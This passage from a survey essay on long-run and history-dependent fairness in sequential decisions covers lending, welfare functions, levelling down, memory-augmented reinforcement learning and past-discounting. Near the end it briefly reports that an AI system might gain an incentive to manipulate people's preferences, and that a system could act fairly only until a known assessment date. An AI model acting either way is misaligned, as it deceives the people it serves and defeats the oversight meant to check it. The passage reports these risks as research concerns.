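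However, the paper's published baseline parameters conflict with its theory. Success earns the bank 2 and raises the borrower's score by 2 points, while failure loses the bank 2 and lowers the borrower's score by 14. Lending to someone with a 70 per cent chance of success would then be profitable for the bank but lower that person's score on average, which puts them in the extractive category that the theory rules out. The paper may have printed the two losses the wrong way round, since swapping them satisfies the theory's assumption and makes this person an investment candidate.

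The argument that the long-run price is low therefore depends on patient lenders and favourable assumptions about borrowers. Jabbari and Wang themselves describe the early loss as a "down payment" that the lender must be able to absorb.

### Inequality along the way

A target for the end state doesn't limit what happens before it. In the example with two scores, a policy that gives red residents u = 0.02 and d = 0.01 also eventually brings two thirds of them to a high score. The two policies are equally fair by the long-run criterion, but the gap after ten rounds is 42 percentage points under this policy and 11 under the faster one.

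Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that the period before convergence may create short-term fairness problems, and they recommend assessing how that period affects public trust. For example, equality in the fiftieth round does not help a red resident whose shop closed in the second round.

The timing of the assessment can also change which policy looks fairer. In one of Rateike and colleagues' simulations, a non-profit lender's policy maximised people's ability to repay without making a loss in the long run. For about 40 rounds, this policy violated equality of opportunity less than a policy designed to satisfy that criterion in the long run, but it then became highly unfair.

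One answer to this objection is to combine a final target with a limit in every round, as Hu and Zhang do. Their limit covers only the direct effect of group membership, so it would not stop a bank from refusing most red applicants because of their poorer finances. A stricter limit, such as equal approval rates in every round, could bring back harmful over-lending and so delay the equality the bank is aiming for.

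### Chance after equality

Groups that have become equal may not stay equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* models two groups of N people who compete for college places in each generation. Each person is a "high" or "low" type. The college admits high types first and admits each type at the same rate from both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. People who attend end up as high types with probability p. Rejected high types stay high with a lower probability, and rejected low types stay low.

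If the college has places for a share c of the population, the share of high types in each group converges on average to c·p, however unequal the groups were at first. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.9, that is 27 per cent. But chance keeps reopening gaps, which can be large in small groups. In simulations with c = 0.1 and 10 people per group, the largest gap over 100 generations was typically so wide that nearly all high types belonged to one group. With 100 people per group, the largest gap was about half as wide, and it approached zero as the groups grew. Chance alone therefore matters little for a bank with many thousands of customers, but it could matter for promotions in a small firm or a fellowship with few recipients.

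Gaps also close slowly when college is very effective, because a group that has gained places keeps most of the benefit. Near equality, the model's equations multiply the expected gap in each generation by

p·(1 − c) / (1 − c·p)

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this is 0.86, and the gap halves in about five generations. With p = 0.99, halving takes almost fifty. A gap that eventually disappears can therefore last several lifetimes, so a long-run criterion has to specify the period over which it averages.

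A small change to the model makes the gap permanent. Suppose members of the leading group who miss out on college get a slightly better chance of being high types, for example because successful members of their group help them find work. Two groups that start identical then diverge by chance, and this advantage keeps them unequal. With c = 0.3, p = 0.9 and a boost of 0.03, and assuming rejected high types otherwise lose their status, the equations settle at about 35 per cent high types in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other. With a boost of 0.15 or more, the other group ends up with no high types.

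A policymaker who wants lasting equality would have to keep correcting for such an advantage even after the groups become equal. The example also supports judging policies by the groups' long-run outcomes. The college selects the best candidates and satisfies equalized odds in every generation, so neither standard would show that one group is falling permanently behind.

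## The view that overall welfare matters more than gaps

In one of Jabbari and Wang's examples, the bank kept the gap within its limit by refusing nine tenths of the stronger group, which did nothing for the weaker one. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, describes a world where half the people are blind and blinding the other half would make everyone equal. Many people find it abominable to say that this would improve the world in even one respect, because it benefits nobody. If they are right, equality has no value in itself, and a metric that only compares groups leaves out what matters.

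People who accept this objection can still care about who receives a benefit. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates egalitarians, who think it bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, from those who give priority to the worse off. On the priority view, an extra unit of welfare matters more if it goes to someone at 10 than to someone at 100, and the benefit to the person at 10 would matter just as much if the person at 100 did not exist. Utilitarians count every unit equally. Utilitarians and those who hold the priority view can both judge a policy with a *welfare function*, a formula that combines each group's welfare into one number.

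### Levelling down in practice

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down by default. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it flags 70 per cent of the Black patients and 90 per cent of the white patients who will develop cancer (the numbers are invented). The hospital might raise the rate for Black patients to 80 per cent before false alarms become too frequent. To reach parity, it would then have to stop flagging some white patients, which would miss ten more cases for every 100 white patients who will develop cancer without helping any Black patients.

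This happens because parity requires equal rates without specifying how high they should be. Rates of 80 per cent for both groups satisfy it, and so do rates of zero. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that passes the test. Changing decisions in the least certain cases reduces accuracy least, so the method raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Raising the worse-served group's rate all the way to the other group's original rate would mean overriding more certain predictions.

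Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both behaved this way. That alone does not prove levelling down, since with a fixed number of loans or hospital beds, one group may have to lose for the other to gain. They also cite a clearer case from computer vision, where Zietlow and others found that most methods for equalising the share of true cases detected lowered that share for every group. They propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates.

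Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found levelling down in a working system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts its bids for housing adverts so that the race and gender of the audience match those of the eligible users more closely. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, one with the adjustment and one without. The adjustment reduced the mismatch, but the adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12 per cent. In four of the six pairs that advertised a hair product, both of the groups being compared lost exposure. The researchers also tested a method that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

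Narrowing a gap without making the better-off group worse off can require more money. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, a 2026 paper on environmental policy, compares a policy that minimises the gap between richer and poorer areas with one that maximises total welfare. The first policy gave the richer areas less than the second did. To keep the gap small without that loss, the budget had to grow by at least half when money was tight, and by at least a fifth when it was more plentiful.

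### Four welfare functions

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the returns of n groups, and let v₍₁₎ be the smallest of them, v₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. The main welfare functions are:

- Utilitarian: v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ
- Maximin: v₍₁₎
- Nash: v₁ · v₂ · … · vₙ
- Generalised Gini: w₁·v₍₁₎ + w₂·v₍₂₎ + … + wₙ·v₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Maximin is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off group. Some researchers take the nth root of the Nash product, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as their returns are certain. The Gini weights are assigned to ranks, unlike the caring coefficients discussed earlier, which are assigned to particular people, so if two groups swap places, the larger weight moves to whichever is now worse off.

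Suppose a bank can choose between four policies, which give the red and blue groups the returns in the first column. The Gini weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Returns (red, blue) | Gap | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | **0** | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 |
| (5, 45) | 40 | **50** | 225 | 5 | 18.3 |
| (14, 30) | 16 | 44 | **420** | 14 | **19.3** |
| (17, 21) | 4 | 38 | 357 | **17** | 18.3 |

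Each of the first four measures selects a different policy. Minimizing the gap selects (10, 10), although both groups would do better under either of the last two policies. The Gini measure never selects (10, 10). It selects (5, 45) when the weight on the worse-off group is below 0.625, (14, 30) when the weight is between 0.625 and 0.75, and (17, 21) when it is above 0.75.

A single parameter can also move between the other three functions. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes the *generalised mean*:

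( (v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

This ranks policies by the sum of their values when p = 1, by the product as p approaches 0, and by the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. In the example, (5, 45) is ranked first at p = 1, (14, 30) at p near 0, and (17, 21) already at p = −2. The *α-fair utility* that Reuel and Ma describe for computer networks is the same family, with α = 1 − p.

Another approach subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, but too large a penalty rewards levelling down again. *Measure of Morality* (2025) studies the score S·(1 − λG), where S is the sum, G is the Gini index of inequality and λ sets the size of the penalty. With two groups, this equals the sum minus λ/2 times the gap. At λ = 3, the policy (17, 21) scores 32, while (17, 17) scores 34, so the bank would raise its score by taking 4 from the blue group and giving it to nobody. In the two-group case,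 levelling down can raise the score only when λ is above 2. At exactly 2, the score is twice the minimum.

### What the functions assume about comparing gains

Parfit states that his examples assume each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it. The welfare functions rely on this assumption to different degrees. A sum requires a common unit for gains, but each group's scale can start anywhere. The minimum requires knowing which group is worse off. Generalised Gini welfare requires both.

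Nash welfare doesn't require measuring every group's returns in the same unit. Suppose an analyst records blue returns in units ten times as large, so that 45 becomes 4.5 and 21 becomes 2.1. The sum is now highest for (17, 21) and the minimum is highest for (5, 45), but the product is still highest for (14, 30), since every product has shrunk by the same factor. This is useful when one group's benefit is measured in money and another's in waiting time.

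However, the product needs a meaningful zero. If each group already has 100 before the bank acts and the analyst counts that too, maximizing the product selects (5, 45), because 105 × 145 is larger than 114 × 130. Negative returns are also a problem because two losses multiply to a positive number. A lender whose loans can lower people's credit scores would therefore have to choose a baseline before using Nash welfare, and that choice could determine which policy it selects.

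Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an argument for the product from four axioms:

1. If one group gains and none loses, the score must rise.
2. The ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each group's returns under them.
3. Swapping the groups' names must not change the score.
4. If a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must score the same as it does.

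They prove that only Nash welfare, or a score that ranks policies in the same way, satisfies all four axioms. (Nash welfare satisfies the first axiom only when returns are positive, because (0, 5) and (0, 10) both have a product of 0.) The result depends mostly on the second axiom. Together with the third, it implies that doubling one group's return from 1 to 2 exactly offsets halving another's from 50 to 25. Someone who can compare the two groups' gains directly may see no reason to accept this trade-off. They can use the theorem to see what adopting Nash welfare would commit them to, but not as a reason to adopt it.

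Even a designer who maximises the product of returns may not be giving priority to the worse off. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms. If the returns are incomes, and each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, then maximising the product also maximises total well-being, which is the utilitarian goal. A designer can therefore choose this formula because of a moral view about the worse off or because of a factual assumption about how income affects well-being.

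### The order of averaging

Most policies have uncertain results, so a designer has to decide whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. Let G be the list of returns that people actually end up with, and W the welfare function. The two options are

W(E[G]), the welfare of the expected returns

E[W(G)], the expected welfare

For a utilitarian sum, the welfare of expected returns equals the expected welfare. For the minimum, Gini welfare and the nth root of the Nash product, the welfare of expected returns is at least as large as the expected welfare and can be much larger. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a policy that gives a return of 1 to one of two people at random. The table compares this policy with always choosing Ann and with a slightly wasteful way of sharing. The figures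 are the same whether the welfare function W is the minimum or the square root of the product.

| | Expected returns (Ann, Ben) | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always gets the good | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both get 0.45 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The coin toss is best when judged by expected returns, but it always leaves one person with nothing. Fan and colleagues don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs, so they use expected welfare, which favours sharing.

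When a good cannot be divided, as with a donor kidney, the coin toss has no higher expected welfare than always choosing Ann. Expected welfare therefore does not capture the reason people hold lotteries. Parfit notes that justice may require a fair lottery in such cases. Expected welfare is the better guide to how people end up, but expected returns better measure whether they had equal chances.

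Repetition narrows the difference. If Ann and Ben toss a coin for each of 100 goods, both expect 50, and the less lucky one gets about 46 on average. A customer who applies for many small loans also gets repeated chances, but a patient waiting for one kidney does not.

The order also affects how hard the problem is. When the agent knows the MDP, it can efficiently compute the policy with the best Nash welfare of expected returns. But Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can in general get arbitrarily close to the best *expected* Nash welfare. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to divide indivisible items among people to maximise the product of their benefits. It turns each item into a state and each choice of who receives it into an action, so an efficient algorithm for expected Nash welfare would also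 solve the division problem.

### Learning to maximise welfare

Welfare functions other than the sum cannot be added up over time like an ordinary reward. For example, the lowest total reward of any group generally differs from the sum of the lowest group rewards at each step. The agent therefore has to predict each group's return separately and combine the predictions when it chooses an action.

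*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) adapted three standard algorithms to generalised Gini welfare. Two of them adjust the policy directly. For each group, they estimate which change to the policy would raise that group's return. They then add these changes together, giving the most weight to the group currently worst off, and re-rank the groups as training continues.

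Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulations of two endangered species, a road junction with four approaches, and a data centre with 16 computers sharing bandwidth. Each Gini weight was half the one before. In all three simulations, the adapted algorithms achieved higher Gini welfare than the originals and spread the benefits more evenly. In the species simulation, the total population was somewhat lower as a result, and at the junction the average wait was longer. The researchers describe the loss at the junction as limited.

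Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, aims to maximise expected welfare. It adds what each user has already received to what that user can still expect, and takes the action that gives these totals the highest welfare. They tested it with Nash welfare on a simulated taxi that serves several routes. A taxi that maximised a weighted sum made the most trips overall but neglected the harder routes, even with the best weights the researchers could find. The Welfare Q-Learning taxi had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total.

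In another simulation, agents collected gold, gems and swords. An agent that maximized a weighted sum neglected the swords, so the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50. It then collected swords and ignored the gems. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture in both cases, as expected, because its objective does not depend on the units used. However, it learned more slowly as the number of users grew.

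Mandal and Gan study learning speed theoretically, using *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy during training. Their upper bounds on regret for Nash welfare grow exponentially with the number of groups n, while those for the minimum and for Gini welfare do not depend on n. Much of this growth comes from the scale of Nash welfare, which is the product of the groups' returns. If each return can be as high as H, the product can be as high as Hⁿ, so shortfalls can also be very large. When each bound is divided by the highest possible score, the bound for Nash welfare is only about n times the bound for the minimum.

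These experiments are weak evidence about people. The "users" are often species, roads or types of treasure, and the simulation provides their exact returns, which a bank's data would not.

Developers face the same choice of welfare function when they train a language model on ratings from people who disagree. Suppose one style of answer satisfies 90 per cent of raters completely (a score of 1) and the rest not at all (0), while another scores 0.8 with the same majority and 0.7 with the minority. The first style has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.79, but the second is better under maximin because its lowest score is 0.7 rather than 0. Reuel and Ma list fairness in this kind of training as a research gap.

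### The egalitarian reply

A welfare function that rises whenever one group gains and no group loses will never score levelling down as an improvement. For the same reason, it rises even when the gap grows, as long as no group loses. Suppose the groups' returns are (10, 12) at first, (11, 30) after ten years and (12, 80) after twenty. The sum, the product, the minimum and every version of Gini welfare rise, while the gap grows from 2 to 68. Temkin makes this point against the priority view, which permits vast increases in inequality for slight improvements to the worse off.

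Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down, such as blinding the sighted to make them equal to the blind, is better in one respect but much worse overall. Parfit (2012) finds this answer insufficient, because a moral theory can also be wrong about what makes an outcome better in one respect.

Temkin instead disputes the premise behind the objection, that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody. One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit's own work. If a policy uses up resources and changes who is born, the people who live later may have poorer lives than others would have had. The policy is not worse for them, since they would not otherwise have existed, yet many people think it makes the outcome worse. Anyone who agrees must give up the premise and needs another reason to dismiss inequality that harms nobody.

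Whichever side of this dispute is right, large gaps can harm the people at the bottom, for example when richer residents outbid them for housing or gain power over them. A defender of welfare functions can answer that the red group's return should already include such harm. This is right in principle, but a bank that measures returns in loans or credit scores leaves the harm out. Its objective is then incomplete in the same way as one that ignores the groups altogether.

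Measuring the gap alongside welfare would at least make this visible. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize parity as a target but accept it as a useful warning sign. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for agents trained on Gini welfare. In a simulation with gold, gems and stones, the agent with the highest welfare score also had a comparatively wide spread between the three, because it collected so much more of its most plentiful resource.

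## The view that fairness depends on the whole history

A welfare score or a gap between groups usually summarises what each group has received by the end, so two policies can have the same result even if one made a group wait for years. The other views also use little of the history. A per-round parity test is applied to each month separately, and the meritocratic rule compares only actions available at the same moment.

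*Remembering to Be Fair*, by Alamdari, Klassen, Creager and McIlraith, argues that fairness generally depends on the history of a process. Its running example is a shop that hands out doughnuts. It seems fair to give the next doughnut to whoever has had the fewest, but a list of the people at the counter now does not show who that is. The paper calls fairness *non-Markovian* when the current state and action are not enough to judge it.

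### Fairness schemes

The published version (2024) describes a fairness criterion by a *fairness scheme* ⟨U, W_ex, B⟩ with three parts:

- U(t) is a list of numbers, one per stakeholder, that measure how well each has done up to step t.
- B(t) is 1 if the scheme assesses fairness at step t, and 0 if it does not.
- W_ex combines the lists from all the assessed steps into a single score.

If t₁, …, tₖ are the assessed steps, the score is

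W_ex( U(t₁), U(t₂), …, U(tₖ) )

A *long-term* scheme assesses fairness only on the final list, a *periodic* scheme at regular intervals, and an *anytime* scheme at every step. A *bounded* scheme assesses it when certain events occur, such as the delivery of each million vaccine doses or the end of a box of 24 doughnuts.

Vaccine distribution shows why the choice matters. Suppose a distributor can send 20,000 doses a month to one of two equally large countries, A and B. Large batches may be more efficient, so A gets the deliveries in months 1 and 2, and B gets those in months 3 and 4. Let U be each country's total so far and W_ex the average gap between the totals, so 0 is a perfect score. The table compares this schedule with two others.

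| Deliveries | Gap after each month (thousands) | Long-term | Every two months | Anytime | Lowest share of months in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20, 40, 20, 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| A, B, A, B | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 50% |
| A, B, B, A | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 75% |

All three schedules have perfect long-term scores, although B had no vaccine for two months under the batch schedule. The last column uses a measure from the paper's 2023 preliminary version. Each country's share is the fraction of months in which it has the highest total, with ties counted for both, and the measure is the lower of the two shares. It distinguishes the two alternating schedules, which have identical gaps, because under A, B, A, B, country B catches up twice but never leads.

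Assessing fairness after every 40,000 doses gives the same scores as assessing it every two months, provided that deliveries run on time. If a shipment is late, only the bounded scheme delays the assessment until it arrives.

The preliminary version also has a looser kind of periodic fairness, which requires at least one fair moment in every stretch of k steps. Its example is a research group in which every student must get to present at least once in any three months. It defines a policy as *fair in the limit* if the policy's fairness score approaches the maximum over time. After some point, such a policy stays close to fair at every step, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

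### Choosing when to assess

*Towards Responsible AI* points out that if fairness is assessed only at a single known date, a system can act fairly until the final assessed decision and then become biased. Repeated assessments prevent this only if each one covers every decision from the beginning. In Xu and colleagues' example, the groups had equal approval rates in each of two rounds but a large gap overall, because they applied at different times.

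In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) build shields that override some of a classifier's decisions to keep the gap within a limit on the assessment dates. For a single date, the shields guarantee this in every run, whereas most methods guarantee it only on average. Without a shield, the classifiers they tested broke the limit at the end of the period in 44 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equality of opportunity. In tests over ten periods, shields that treated each period separately met the demographic parity limit in about 96 per cent of runs, and shields that took account of earlier periods met it in every run. The loss of utility was small in most cases, but it exceeded 50 per cent when the shields enforced equality of opportunity between men and women in a German credit dataset.

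Anytime fairness leaves the fewest gaps in the assessment, but Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* that a high anytime score may be difficult or impossible to achieve, depending on W_ex. If W_ex is the product of every country's total in every month, all three vaccine schedules score 0, because one country has nothing after the first delivery. Klassen and colleagues use this kind of product in an example about an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. They assess the assistant only after every ten meals, which leaves time to satisfy each friend at least once.

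Knowing the future does not always make it possible to keep an allocation fair at every step. *Temporal Fair Division* (Chen, 2026) studies a planner who must allocate items one at a time and knows in advance the whole sequence and how much each person values every item. One common standard is *envy-freeness up to one item*, which means that nobody prefers another person's share once one item is removed from it. Earlier work had shown that, with three or more people, even this planner cannot always meet the standard after every arrival. Chen's algorithm guarantees a weaker version for three people, in which each person values their own share at least half as much as anyone else's share with one item removed.

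The standard is harder to meet for chores. Chen proves that, with three or more people, no matter how large a factor the standard is relaxed by, there are cases where every allocation violates the relaxed version at some point. But a planner can always satisfy a different standard, *proportionality up to one item*. For goods, this means that at every step each of n people would have at least 1/n of the total value, by their own reckoning, if they received one more item. So whether an anytime requirement can be met depends on the comparison it uses. The vaccine example is easy because the doses are identical, and taking turns keeps the countries within one delivery of each other.

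Klassen and colleagues apply fairness schemes to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. A single decision may satisfy only some of them, but a sequence can satisfy different people at different times, which they call *temporal pluralism*. They also note that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to manipulate people into having similar preferences. A high satisfaction score might then be a result of that manipulation.

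### Why the current step is not enough

The preliminary version of *Remembering to Be Fair* proves that some fairness goals cannot be functions of the current step. Two people, X and Y, receive doughnuts one at a time, so there is one state and two possible actions. Let the fairness function be the difference between their totals:

F = | doughnuts given to X − doughnuts given to Y |

If X gets every doughnut, F eventually exceeds any given number. But an MDP with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many combinations (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state. A function of (s, a, s′) can take only finitely many values, so it cannot equal F at every step. Adding more states does not help if their number stays finite.

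The usual remedy is *memory augmentation*. The designer adds a memory m to the state and specifies how each step changes it:

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

In the doughnut shop, m can be the list of totals. U then depends only on the current state and memory, and the agent can use methods designed for ordinary MDPs.

The published version proves that a finite memory suffices exactly when U is *value-regular*, meaning that U takes finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a history step by step and has a fixed number of internal states. The proof builds the memory by running one automaton for each value and recording their states. Conversely, any finite memory that determines U already works as such an automaton.

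Strict turn-taking passes this test because the memory needs to record only whose turn it is and whether anyone has broken the order. The exact difference in doughnuts fails the test only if the process can run forever. Over 100 steps, the difference cannot exceed 100, so a finite memory is enough.

A designer still has to decide what to record. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) keeps the full history, such as every job applicant and hiring decision, and can apply a fairness criterion to any stretch of it. For demographic parity, Cano and colleagues need only four counters, which track the applicants and approvals in each group. If two histories have the same counts, the same later decisions would pass the test after either one, so the shield can treat them alike. The number of possible combinations of counts over T decisions grows at most in proportion to T⁴, while the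 number of possible histories grows exponentially.

### Learning with a memory

A larger state makes learning slower, because the agent rarely sees the same totals twice. *Remembering to Be Fair* proposes an algorithm called FairQCM, which gets several lessons from each step. It builds on Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

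1. It chooses some imagined memories, such as totals slightly higher than the real ones.
2. It takes an action and observes what happens.
3. It works out how the same action and outcome would have changed each imagined memory, and what the fairness score would have been.
4. It learns from the imagined experiences as well as the real one.

Suppose three people have had 4, 2 and 3 doughnuts, and the second person gets the next one. The real totals become 4, 3 and 3. Imagined totals of 5, 3 and 4 would become 5, 4 and 4. In a test with three people, the researchers added either one or two doughnuts to each total, which gave eight imagined experiences for each real one. This works because the totals affect the fairness score but not who comes to the counter next.

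FairQCM chooses the imagined memories before it sees the outcome, so the standard proof that Q-learning converges still applies when the agent stores its estimates in a table. If the agent instead imagined extra experiences only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate its chance of winning.

The main doughnut experiment had five people, each at the counter with probability 0.8, and 100 steps per episode. At each step the agent received the sum of log(total + 1) over all five people, where total is the number of doughnuts a person has received so far, or 0 if it gave the doughnut to someone who was absent. This reward is an anytime form of Nash welfare, and adding 1 to each total keeps it finite when someone has no doughnuts. The researchers compared FairQCM with agents that remembered the full totals, only each person's lead over the lowest total, or totals that reset to zero whenever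 everyone was equal. Another agent used a recurrent neural network, which had to learn what to remember. FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than the others and needed less training.

In the lending experiment, groups A and B had two people each, with starting credit scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The bank could make one loan per step for 40 steps. Its reward at each step was minus the gap between the two groups' loan totals, with a penalty of 40 for lending to someone who had not applied. It lost a further 400 at the end if its profit margin was below 10 per cent. FairQCM again achieved better fairness scores for the same number of training episodes.

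The simulations are very small, and a programmer could have solved the doughnut problem directly. The best possible policy, which the researchers wrote by hand as a benchmark in the three-person version, is to give people doughnuts in turn. A learning algorithm is more useful when transport or profit requirements rule out such a simple policy. The lending score also adds up each group's loans, so it would not change if a bank gave all of group A's loans to one of the group's two members.

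### Discounting the past

A memory of totals keeps growing for as long as the system runs. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, call this *perfect recall* and propose letting old benefits fade. If uᵢ(t) is person i's benefit at step t and Zᵢ(t) is the memory of that person's benefits, the update is

Zᵢ(t) = γ_p·Zᵢ(t−1) + uᵢ(t)

The past-discount factor γ_p lies between 0 and 1. At γ_p = 1 the agent has perfect recall, and at γ_p = 0 it considers only the current step. If no single benefit exceeds u_max, perfect recall can produce a total of up to (t + 1)·u_max, which has no limit. With γ_p below 1, the memory never exceeds

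u_max / (1 − γ_p)

With u_max = 1 and γ_p = 0.99, the limit is 100. If a designer divides the memory into increments of 0.1, the discounted memory has about 1,000 possible values per person, however long the process runs, while perfect recall has about 100,000 after 10,000 time steps. With ten people, there are about 10³⁰ combinations instead of 10⁵⁰, so a bounded memory can still have an enormous number of possible states.

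Storing averages instead of totals does not solve the problem. An average cannot exceed u_max, but the agent needs the number of steps so far to update it, and that number also grows without limit. As the average covers more steps, each new decision changes it less, which weakens the agent's training signal.

Kumar and Yeoh tested several values of γ_p with ten people competing for two items at each step. The benefit of an item was a random number between 0 and 1, except for two advantaged people, whose benefit was always at least 0.8. The agent's reward weighted improvements in the welfare of the remembered benefits at 0.9 and total benefit at 0.1. They trained every agent for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated each setting ten times.

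The agent with no memory kept favouring the advantaged pair. Perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. Agents with a discounted memory could still learn fair policies at that length. The best γ_p depended on the welfare function. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but minimum welfare needed a longer memory (γ_p = 0.99) because it changes only when the worst-off person's position does.

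These results support discounting the past as a training aid, but they do not show that fairness itself should discount it. Kumar and Yeoh scored every agent on undiscounted totals, and the agents trained with discounting did better by that measure. A designer can therefore train with γ_p = 0.99 and still judge the result on the full record.

The failure of perfect recall also depended on the training budget. A budget of a million steps allows 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that some of the weaker agents seemed to be catching up near the end of training, and that perfect recall might succeed with much longer training. Storing ten totals is easy, and an allocator that always served the two people with the lowest totals would need no training.

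An agent can also keep its memory small without discounting. If a criterion depends only on differences between people's totals, the agent can record how far each person's total is above the lowest, as one of the doughnut agents did. These numbers stay small as long as the policy keeps the totals close together, and they still preserve every imbalance between people.

### The vaccine example with a fading memory

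Discounting can change which country appears to be ahead. The table applies γ_p = 0.5 to the batch schedule, with doses in thousands.

| Month | Delivery to | Full totals (A, B) | Ahead | Discounted totals (A, B) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20, 0 | A by 20 | 20, 0 | A by 20 |
| 2 | A | 40, 0 | A by 40 | 30, 0 | A by 30 |
| 3 | B | 40, 20 | A by 20 | 15, 20 | B by 5 |
| 4 | B | 40, 40 | Equal | 7.5, 30 | B by 22.5 |

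After three months, B has received half as many doses as A but has a higher discounted total. After four months, both have received the same number of doses, but B's discounted total is 22,500 higher. An agent that evened out the discounted totals would send the fifth delivery to A. With γ_p = 0.9, B's lead after four months is 7,220, and B leads at that point for any γ_p below 1.

Ordinary discounting of later rewards gives the opposite result. With a discount factor of 0.5 counted from the first month, A's return is 30,000 and B's is 7,500, so A leads by 22,500. Ordinary discounting would be the better measure if early doses protected people during the worst of an outbreak. Past-discounting would be better if protection wore off within a few months, because B's people would then be better protected at the end. A designer therefore needs to know how the vaccine works before deciding which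 doses should count for less.

### Whether past claims should fade

In Kumar and Yeoh's main example in favour of discounting, Alice is the only participant for ten steps and accumulates a large total. Bob joins at step 11, and an agent with perfect recall may give him many of the later items so that he can catch up. Kumar and Yeoh say this could be unfair to Alice, who gained her early benefits while Bob was absent.

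Suppose there is one item per step, worth 1 to either person, and the agent maximises the lower of the two remembered totals. With perfect recall, Bob gets the next ten items. With γ_p = 0.9, he gets the next five before Alice gets one, and with γ_p = 0.5, he gets only the next one.

Suppose that Carol was present from the start, wanted every item and got none. Her remembered total is zero, like Bob's, so the agent treats her the same way. With γ_p = 0.9, she gets five items in a row and then roughly takes turns with Alice, who stays about five items ahead. Discounting spares Alice from compensating a newcomer, but it also halves the compensation for someone the agent passed over ten times.

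The designer could handle Bob's case more directly by starting both accounts when he arrives, but that requires knowing why he was absent. If he had just moved to town, the agent may not need to compensate him for the earlier steps. If he had stopped applying after repeated refusals, as people do in Palit and colleagues' lending simulator, his absence is part of the unfairness. The latecomer example is therefore a good reason to record who was eligible and why, though it only weakly supports discounting everyone's past.

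Kumar and Yeoh also appeal to the psychological tendency to give less weight to distant events and to forgive old wrongs more readily. One study they cite, *Close or Distant Past?* (Li et al., 2021), shows that this depends on who is remembering. Li et al. asked 258 Serbs and 219 Bosniaks to read about a massacre of civilians and mark how distant it felt on a scale from 0 to 100. Bosniaks, the main victims of the Bosnian War, gave an average of 40, and Serbs, whose side was the main perpetrator, gave an average of 53.

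Among Bosniaks who read about crimes against their own group, those who felt further from the events wanted less punishment and were more willing to reconcile. Among Serbs who read about crimes by their own group, those who felt further away were less supportive of punishing the perpetrators and had less empathy for the victims.

In another experiment, 226 Americans read an invented report of prisoner abuse involving the United States and Iran. Those who strongly glorified their country felt the abuse was more recent when Americans were the victims than when they were the perpetrators. Those who glorified it least felt the abuse was more recent when Americans were the perpetrators.

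War crimes are very different from doughnuts or loans, but these results make it hard to justify a single γ_p by appealing to how people remember. A designer would have to decide whose sense of time to copy, and copying the perpetrators' would make their obligations fade faster. Discounting also differs from forgiveness, because an agent with γ_p below 1 reduces every claim whether or not the injured person has chosen to forgive.

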